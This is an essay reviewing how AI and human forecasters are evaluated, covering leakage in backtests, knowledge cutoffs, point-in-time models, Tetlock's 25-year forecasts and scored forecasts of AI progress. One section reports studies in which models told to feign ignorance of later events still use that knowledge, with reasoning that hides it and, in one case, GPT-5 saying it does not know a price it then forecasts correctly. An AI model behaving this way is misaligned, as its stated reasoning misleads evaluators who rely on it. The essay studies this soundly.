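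| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained a major clue from after the forecast date | 71% | 81% |
| revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

These shares may be too high. With 100 pages per question, a grader that wrongly flagged one page in 200 would produce at least one false alarm on 39% of questions. The grader gave the same grade as human annotators on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements differed by one grade.

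A forecasting experiment shows that many of the flagged pages were real leaks. El Lahib and colleagues took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page that seemed to reveal the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only the clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages containing major clues or answers. A real system would read the leaky pages mixed in with clean ones, so it might gain less. But if it gained as much on 41% of questions and nothing on the rest, its average score would improve by 0.055, twice the superforecasters' 2024 lead.

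The leaks are often hard to spot. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a forecast date in November 2021, Google returned a database that was first published in 2017 but whose editors kept adding launches until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that was harmless itself but appeared next to a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also leak an answer. A forecaster who sees a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war can infer that there was none by 2024.

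Leakage is worse for older forecast dates because pages have had more time to accumulate updates. Among questions opened in 2021 and 2022, 46 to 48% of pages contained later information, compared with about 27% for questions opened in 2025. Backtesting ten-year forecasts would require questions opened in 2016, for which leakage would presumably be even worse.

Search results can also leak later events through their order, even if every page is old, because today's search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to the time before December 2018. The city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although few people outside the field had a reason to care about it before the pandemic.

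### Knowledge cutoffs and pretended ignorance

Even with search turned off, a model may remember the outcome of an event. Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, and they don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Training on human ratings can add newer information, and so can the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. When Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official one, it gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They admit that it could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October.

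A larger test suggests that models usually don't know economic and financial figures from after their stated cutoffs. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the right value for American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. GPT-5's accuracy dropped after the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. These results don't show that the same is true of political questions, because a model can remember a war or an election better than a month's inflation rate.

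The simplest way to get a longer backtest would be to tell a model to ignore what it knows about later events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models on 477 Metaculus questions, some resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after all of them. The models naturally did better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions, but only 33% on questions about politics and geopolitics, such as the treaty question.

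Some of the remaining gap may not come from memory. The earlier questions resolved within about sixteen months of the pretended date and the later ones more than two years after it, so even a forecaster with no knowledge of the outcomes would probably have found the earlier ones easier. Li and colleagues make a better comparison by giving two models the same questions. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23.

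Reading the model's reasoning doesn't help detect the problem. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others (0.086 against 0.064), although nearly 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events.

Qian and colleagues found the same with a simpler instruction, which told the model to assume that today was a given date in the past and answer accordingly. The instruction reduced the share of facts whose outcome GPT-5 said it already knew from 39% to 1%, but the model's accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, where guessing would have given about 27%. For example, when told that it was the last day of 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, but its forecast was the correct $55.51. Keeping only the facts that a model says it doesn't know doesn't solve the problem either, because GPT-5 was right about 61% of those.

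### The parity claims of 2024

Backtests produced the first claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters. Halawi and colleagues claimed only to be approaching human level. Later in 2024, Phan, Khoja and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed to surpass it in a report called *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Their system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd.

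Even without leaks, a gap of 0.0018 would have been weak evidence, because detecting it would take more than 40,000 questions under the assumptions used earlier for comparing leading forecasters. The system also needed Platt scaling to beat the crowd. Its raw forecasts scored 0.0999, and nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts.

Leaks were also plausible. The system searched Google with a date filter, and critics questioned whether the model's knowledge ended where Phan and colleagues assumed. The team had added a filter to remove articles that mentioned later events, but Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter can itself help the forecaster. Suppose a publisher corrected a mistaken 2023 article in 2024. The original would have misled a forecaster in 2023, but the filter would remove the article from the backtest because the correction mentions later events.

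The system might also have found the crowd's forecast on the web and copied it. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it.

Halawi tested Phan and colleagues' system on different questions in September 2024 and reported that the result did not hold. AI also did worse than superforecasters and Pros in the live tests of 2024. Both are harder to beat than the crowd, so the live results don't directly refute Phan and colleagues. In 2025, another backtest put the AIA Forecaster level with superforecasters, about a year before live results showed AI at that level. Backtests have so far been right about where AI forecasting was heading, but early, so anyone who relied on them in 2024 would have overestimated AI forecasters at the time.

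### Cleaner backtests

The usual advice on search is to save copies of web pages before the questions resolve and let the system read only those. *Bench to the Future* (FutureSearch, 2025) does this but ranks the saved pages with today's Google, so hindsight can affect which ones the system sees first. Ranking pages only by counting matching words would avoid this, but would probably find worse pages. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved pages but did not test how much they help.

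To keep answers from leaking through the model's memory, evaluators can start the backtest a few months after the stated training cutoff, or at the release date, since the model can't have trained on text written later. They can also measure the cutoff by testing the model on dated facts, as Qian and colleagues recommend.

Paleka and colleagues also recommend using several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date, to guard against lucky bets on a single election.

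These remedies work well for short questions. For long ones, they run into a limit that better procedures can't remove.

### The longest clean horizon

A clean backtest can't reach further than the time since the model's training text ended. If the forecast date is earlier than the cutoff, the model may remember the answer, and if the question resolves later than today, nobody can score it. So

longest clean horizon = today − knowledge cutoff

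A five-year backtest needs a model whose training text ended at least five years ago. Current models were trained on much more recent text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as the end of the training data, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Both companies have since released newer versions, which presumably don't allow longer backtests.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Longest clean horizon on 5 December 2026 |
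|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 7 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 2 years 2 months |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 3 years 1 month |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 5 years 2 months |

The training text of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, ended only just long enough ago for a five-year test. A ten-year test would need a model whose training text ended in 2016, before modern language models existed.

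Most questions in a backtest also have much shorter horizons than the maximum. If forecast dates and resolution dates fall at random within a five-month window, the average horizon is a third of the window, about seven weeks. Giving the model saved news from after its cutoff shortens the horizon further, because the forecast date then has to be later than the news. A fair comparison of several models also has to start after the latest of their cutoffs, which shortens the window.

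The backtesting window available when a model is released is also shrinking. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a little over four months after its training data ended, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. For Fable 5.1, the gap was two months. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting may become impossible if developers begin to update their models continuously.

Waiting for models to age doesn't help much either. A clean five-year backtest of Claude Fable 5.1 will be possible in mid-2031, but Anthropic has promised to keep the model available only until September 2027. A clean backtest of a new model also saves hardly any time over a live test, since someone who collected and stored the model's five-year forecasts on its release day would wait almost exactly as long for the scores.

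### Accuracy as training text ages

Older models can be tested at horizons of a few years, and Daily Oracle's questions span enough time to do so. Dai and colleagues gave eight models these questions without any news. Between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%.

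Part of the fall comes from refusals, which Dai and colleagues counted as wrong answers. Two models from Mistral refused often and ended well below 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Without those two models, the drop in average accuracy from 2020 to 2024 is 9.5 percentage points instead of 11.9.

The overall averages also mix memory with forecasting, because each model's training text covered the early events but not the late ones. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 67% in 2022 to 56% in 2023, the year its training text ended. GPT-3.5's results are better for seeing how accuracy changes after that point, since its training text ended in September 2021.

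| GPT-3.5's accuracy | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 60% | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |

On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 lost six points in the first full year after the cutoff and hardly anything in the next two. This is weak evidence that a model forecasts almost as well three years ahead as one year ahead, because the questions contain shortcuts. DeBERTa could get up to 80% of them right without any knowledge of events, and Dai and colleagues concede that the wrong options, which a language model invented, may be less plausible than the right one. GPT-3.5 may have been ruling out implausible options, which is as easy for questions about 2024 as for questions about 2022.

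The shortcuts should help equally in every year, so they don't explain why accuracy declined. Lack of foresight doesn't fully explain it either. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article containing the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later questions. The researchers attribute this to outdated language in the models' training data. Letting the models search for recent articles also raised accuracy without stopping the decline. So old training text does seem to hurt forecasts, but Daily Oracle can't separate that effect from the effect of a longer horizon.

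### Models trained only on old text

The other way to get a long horizon without leaked answers is to train a new model only on old text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a version of ChronoGPT trained only on text published up to 1999, so an evaluator can test it on more than two decades of later events. The paper acknowledges that the model falls well short of the state of the art.

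How far point-in-time models fall short of ordinary ones depends mostly on their size and training data. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) presents a series with one model for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The largest have 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On seven tests of common sense and comprehension, the 2024 model averaged 58.1%, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. A Gemma model a quarter as large got 58.5%. These results are less favorable than the paper's conclusion that avoiding leakage reduces performance very little. Long backtests also depend on the earliest versions, which were trained on the least text.

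Small dated models may contain too little knowledge to be worth testing. Qian and colleagues tested their financial facts on eleven such models, each with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The models picked the right answer 25 to 30% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, whether the fact came from before or after their cutoff.

Some researchers have trained models with much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model with a cutoff just before the First World War. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on books, newspapers, patents and court cases published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers call a second world war unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and penny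 novels.

Levine and colleagues also made a first attempt to measure talkie's foresight over decades. They used the model to calculate how improbable the wording was in each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is far from a forecasting test, because a description of a moon landing or a computer company uses words that nobody used in 1930. Talkie would assign it a low probability even if the model could predict well where the world was going.

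Later information also leaks into models trained on old text, because scanned books can carry modern introductions and archives can misdate them. An earlier version of talkie could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers during training, which gave it some modern habits.

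Such leaks matter more for some purposes than for others. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) used models trained only on text from before a given date to check how much hindsight helped forecast share returns from news. It reported a modest effect that depends on the model and the task. A larger model may well remember more. In Qian and colleagues' test, GPT-5 picked the right month-end share price from four options 59% of the time.

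Dated models could best help the study of short-resolution bias by testing the transfer claim on a small scale. Kelly and colleagues trained their series in two sizes. An evaluator could give both models questions with sixty-day and five-year deadlines, starting from the end of each year from 2013 to 2020, and check whether the larger model's lead at sixty days holds at five years. That gives eight starting dates, though at most two of the five-year periods can be chosen without overlap. Nobody seems to have done this yet. Levine and colleagues plan a similar test with larger versions of talkie, to measure how forecasts improve with model size and worsen with horizon.

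The results would not carry over easily to the systems that now match superforecasters. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, and current AI forecasters are far stronger. If the model trained on old text forecast badly over ten years, it might just be too weak. If its ranking against other weak models held up from sixty days to ten years, that would be evidence that forecasting skill transfers between those horizons. No clean backtest of a current system can provide such evidence at present.

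## The record of human forecasts over five to twenty-five years

There is already some evidence on how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of professionals for probabilities of political events over 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last questions resolved in 2022. The exercise was a sideline of the research for Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, in which most forecasts looked one to five years ahead. Few people involved expected the 25-year forecasts to show any skill.

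### The questions of 1988 and 1997

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 did in 1997. Both groups judged how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the declaration with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged how likely 40 border changes were, in which a region would break away or land would pass from one state to another.

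Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters "a sporting chance". He also left out countries like Iceland, because including them would have made the questions easier and the base rate lower. After 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%) had resolved Yes. The five nuclear questions concerned India and Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists of countries, and India was only on the first.

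Forecasters counted as specialists if they said that they had spent a good part of their career on the topic or, in 1997, that they had written about it. Fifteen forecasters qualified as specialists on nuclear proliferation and nine on borders.

The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first gives every event a probability of zero. The second gives every event the true base rate for its topic and horizon, such as 12% for every nuclear candidate over 25 years. Nobody could have followed the second rule in 1997, because it requires knowing what share of the events would happen by 2022. It is perfectly calibrated by construction, so a forecaster can beat it only through discrimination.

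| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear proliferation** | | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| True base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Always zero | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| **Border changes** | | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
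| True base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Always zero | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

### Where specialists did better

On these questions at least, both groups showed skill at forecasting 25 years ahead and beat the base-rate rule on both topics, though the border forecasters did so only narrowly.

The proliferation specialists outperformed the non-specialists almost entirely on discrimination, where they scored 0.046 against 0.023. Both groups were well calibrated. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply by Tetlock and colleagues to three commentators, lists the average 25-year forecasts by country. Specialists gave Pakistan 71% and North Korea 72%, while non-specialists gave 51% and 52%. But the specialists' forecasts weren't higher across the board. They gave lower probabilities to countries that stayed non-nuclear, such as Taiwan (1% against 7%) and Saudi Arabia (6%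 against 14%), although they gave Iran 52%, slightly more than the non-specialists did.

Border specialists had no such lead. Their score was slightly worse, but the difference is well within the range of chance. Error on border questions also grew faster as the horizon lengthened, by 0.005 Brier points a year compared with 0.002 for proliferation questions.

Some growth in error is unavoidable, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and events with middling base rates are harder to forecast. But that doesn't explain the difference between the topics, because the base-rate rule's error grew by 0.08 on both between five and 25 years. The forecasters' error grew by 0.04 on proliferation and 0.09 on borders. The border forecasters' error was a third lower than the rule's at five years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years.

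The reply also measures discrimination by itself, as the chance that an event which happened had been given a higher probability than one which didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Proliferation specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while non-specialists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Discrimination fell more on borders, where expertise had given no advantage at five years. Two topics are too few to establish a general pattern, but this one is worth checking on others.

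One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, thinks expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone knows them. Building a bomb takes known steps, and few governments have both the means and the motive, while borders change for many unrelated reasons. Poast adds in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that outsiders tend to underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon, whereas anyone who reads the news can form a fair idea of a border dispute. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known.

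### Three countries and a coarse scale

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. There were few forecasters, and they spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. A forecaster who thought a country had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons gave the same answer as one who thought it impossible.

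The small number of events is probably a bigger problem than the small number of people. Across both years and all three horizons, the proliferation questions resolved Yes ten times, but only three countries account for all ten, and Pakistan alone for five. Pakistan's tests were also a response to India's. The researchers calculated a p-value below 0.001 for the specialists' lead by treating 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, which considerably overstates the certainty. If the specialists had been wrong about South Asia, little of their lead would remain.

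The researchers did check how the scores would change if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired the bomb, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, the lead would have shrunk but survived. (The later reply says that a chain reaction of this kind would make it vanish fast, which is hard to square with the study's own figures.)

In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, and the non-specialists gave 13%. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used, the non-specialists would have scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85. Nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war, so the result is poor evidence about which group had the better estimate.

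### Misjudging cumulative risk

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance over five years, and thinks the risk is constant, should give 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast risk adds up. Some average the risk, so that a 1% chance per year remains 1% over a century. Others label a country "aggressive", turn that impression into a probability, and then give nearly the same probability however long the period.

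Tetlock's forecasters did better than that. Their probabilities rose by an average of 4 percentage points from five years to ten, and by another 8 from ten to 25. The formula predicted their longer-range answers with an average error of 8 points, compared with 10 for simple addition. But forecasters who started at 10% or more usually raised their longer-range forecasts by less than the formula required. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

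Tetlock and colleagues lean towards treating this shortfall as a bias, though they allow that risks may not be steady. There is another innocent explanation, which is that the forecaster may not know how large the risk is. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a border dispute is live, with a 40% risk every five years, or dead, with none. Her five-year forecast should be 20%. Her 25-year forecast should be

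0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5) = 46%

which is well short of 67%. If the dispute has stayed quiet for ten years, it is probably dead, and the formula ignores this when she enters only her average of 20%.

The border results fit this explanation. About 10% of the possible changes happened within five years. Applying the formula to that average, as if every change had the same constant risk, would have given 41% within 25 years. The actual figure was 23%.

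Two mistakes can also cancel out. A forecaster who sets the five-year probability too high and then raises it too little for longer horizons, giving 50%, 60% and 60%, may be closer to the truth at 25 years than at five. A forecaster can therefore score well at long range despite reasoning poorly about time.

The forecasters showed no general tendency to expect too little change, the bias Sempere suspects in people trained on short questions. At 25 years, their forecasts were on average 6 points too high for proliferation and 3 points too low for borders.

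### Older forecasts of ten years or more

Most other long-range forecasts are much harder to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises to find out how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that the exercises provided very little evidence on this question.

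Vague wording made some forecasts hard to score. In 1964 somebody predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Another forecast from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That could be true of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts were precise, such as the one from 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But even a precise forecast can be hard to score if the data are missing. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, and the available sources had no figures for that exact year.

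Missing probabilities were just as damaging. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if she gave each one a 50% chance, and overconfident if she gave each one 90%. Most of the forecasters gave no probability, or only a word such as "likely" or "possibly", which readers interpret very differently. Usually there was also no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, and often no plan to check them.

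These gaps make even the published success rates hard to interpret. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that a 2013 review by Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those at 11 years or more. A forecast counted as a success if the technology arrived within 30% of the predicted time, so a twenty-year forecast could be six years early or late and still count. A 14% success rate would also show excellent calibration if the forecaster had given each technology a 14% chance.

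Muehlhauser commissioned the same researchers to study at least 400 more long-range forecasts. The 2018 follow-up treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, even when it wasn't one. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, and the researchers marked it as wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. Another forecast said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, but gave no date for when it would become one. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, although he thinks others could find a better way to score its forecasts.

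He also corrects the common belief that *Expert Political Judgment* found expert accuracy fell to about chance after five years. According to a note in Open Philanthropy's review, by the book's measure of discrimination, experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes at one to two years and about 13% at longer horizons, mostly three to five years. The decline was small, but experts were not very accurate even at one to two years.

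### Whether short-range skill carries over

No published study seems to have scored the same people on both questions that resolve in a few weeks and questions that resolve in ten years. The evidence comes from separate studies with different people and questions.

Forecasting skill seems to carry over from a few months to about a year. According to Karvetski's *Superforecasters* (2021), superforecasters emerged from tournaments that US intelligence funded between 2011 and 2015, where they routinely placed in the top 2%. Most questions lasted one to six months. Open Philanthropy's review reproduces a chart from an unpublished report on those tournaments, which compares forecasters at different times before questions closed. About 375 days before the close, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and about as well as they did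 at 125 days. Questions that stay open for more than a year may differ from the rest, so the chart doesn't prove that superforecasters' accuracy holds up on any given question.

The evidence for one to five years is less encouraging. *Expert Political Judgment* found that people forecasting within their own field explained slightly more of the variation than outsiders at one to two years, about 16% compared with 14%, but that both groups explained about 13% at longer horizons. On proliferation, however, the specialists who led at five years still led at 25. An advantage seems to last if it comes from knowing something that stays true.

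Public forecasting sites have plenty of data, but few of their questions take years to resolve. In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Charles Dillon analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists, and only 1,369 of them looked more than five years ahead. Users with over 100 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.153 (lower is better), compared with 0.245 for those who made just one, and this advantage didn't seem to depend on the horizon. That is some evidence that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer horizons, though the users chose their own questions and could judge the outcomes themselves.

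Dillon's scores improved as the horizon lengthened, from 0.162 at under a year to 0.140 at over five years, probably because the questions differed between horizons. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav found that forecasts on the same question got better as its resolution approached.

Dillon also found that events happened less often than users predicted, especially at long horizons. This could result from sorting forecasts by how long the questions actually took to resolve. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, and a user correctly gives it a 40% chance over ten years. If the event happens in the first year, the forecast goes into the under-one-year group. Only questions with no event in the first five years reach the over-five-years group, and just 23% of those resolve Yes. The user would therefore seem badly overconfident at long range,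 even though 40% was the right forecast.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the study best designed to connect short-range and long-range forecasting. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about the next few years and about risks up to 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Forecasters' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

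This result compares short-range accuracy with long-range opinions, because the long-range questions are still open, so it does not show that short-range skill is useless at long range. The correlation would also be zero if accurate forecasters clustered around the right answer and inaccurate ones were scattered evenly on both sides of it. The short-range questions may also have measured skill poorly, since individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, when the Institute will be able to compare the same people's accuracy over a few years with their accuracy over eight.

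Research on economic forecasters gives two reasons to expect rankings to shift. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, studied the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found that some do relatively better in calm periods and others in volatile ones. A tournament lasting one spring may fall entirely within a calm or volatile period, while ten years will probably include both. Long-range forecasting may also take effort away from short-range forecasting. *Do financial analysts providing long-horizon forecasts accurately forecast near-term earnings?* reports that analysts who forecast further ahead are less accurate about near-term earnings, though the difference is smaller among experienced analysts. This doesn't show that they are better at long-range forecasts, but choosing analysts by their near-term accuracy would tend to exclude those who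 make them.

### From human to AI forecasters

The human record is most useful as evidence of how predictable the events were. If people who spent a minute on each country could see in 1997 that North Korea was much more likely than Taiwan to acquire nuclear weapons by 2022, then clues were available, and a capable AI forecaster should be able to use similar ones. Subjects with many unrelated causes, like borders, will presumably be hard for it too. A treaty to slow down AI development looks closer to the border questions, since nobody has watched enough such treaties succeed or fail to know what they require.

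AI forecasters may not share some human weaknesses. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that border specialists had no advantage partly because nobody is an expert on secession in all of Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Canada and Spain. A language model has read about all four. They also think the proliferation specialists' judgement might be reproduced by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its survival is threatened, and whether it would give way to alliances or sanctions. An AI forecaster could research these questions for every country within an hour. It can also apply the cumulative-risk formula without error, although it still has to decide whether the risk is steady and how sure it is of the rate.

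Averaging forecasts may help AI forecasters less than it helped people. In Tetlock's data, averaging improved accuracy most at 25 years, where individual forecasts seem to have contained the most random error. Several runs of one model share their training and many of their mistakes, so averaging them removes less error than averaging forecasts from several people.

The link between short-range and long-range skill is the human result least likely to hold for AI forecasters. The specialists who made forecasts in 1997 had to rely on what they already knew about nuclear weapons, and that knowledge was as useful for predicting 2022 as 2002. An AI forecaster's sixty-day score depends partly on fresh news and market prices, which are much less useful for predicting events decades away.

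An evaluator can't just test a current model on Tetlock's questions, because its training data contains the answers. Even the training data for the version of ChronoGPT limited to text up to 1999 could have included reports of the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, so North Korea is the only nuclear question that resolved Yes after that model's cutoff. The border questions would suit the model better, since Sudan's division and Russia's seizures of land in Georgia and Ukraine all happened after 1999.

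## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Tetlock picked nuclear weapons and borders for his long-range questions because they change slowly. AI strategy requires forecasts about AI, which changes quickly, and some of the best forecasters of elections and wars have been badly wrong about it within a year or two. Nearly all the scored forecasts come from people, because AI forecasters of comparable quality are so new.

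### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament stopped taking forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had made forecasts and argued about them in teams, with cash rewards for persuading others.

Experts and superforecasters ended far apart on long-run risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity) by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

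The experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out. Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the organisers ask for them. In a companion survey, members of the public put the risk of extinction at 5% when they answered in percentages and at 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

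Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not be tested soon. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern could also arise without this bias, since someone who expects a risk to double every year can agree with everyone else about next year and disagree completely about 2100. But the worried group also overestimated how worried the others were about the long run, which is harder to explain that way.

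The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the questions that have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
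| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though their 8.6% for the Olympiad was still low. Over all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters must have done better on some of the others. They did so on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen.

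The finding by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues helps explain why accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk. If worried and unworried forecasters gave similar answers about 2024, their scores for 2024 were bound to be similar, whoever is right about 2100. Their scores may differ more in 2030, when a question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

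### Eighteen months of forecasts

The misses continued after ChatGPT had made language models widely known. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored a year and a half of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. A reader who expected the executives' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

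| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached by spring 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

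Todd was more bullish than most forecasters on the first two, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He did not expect FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030.

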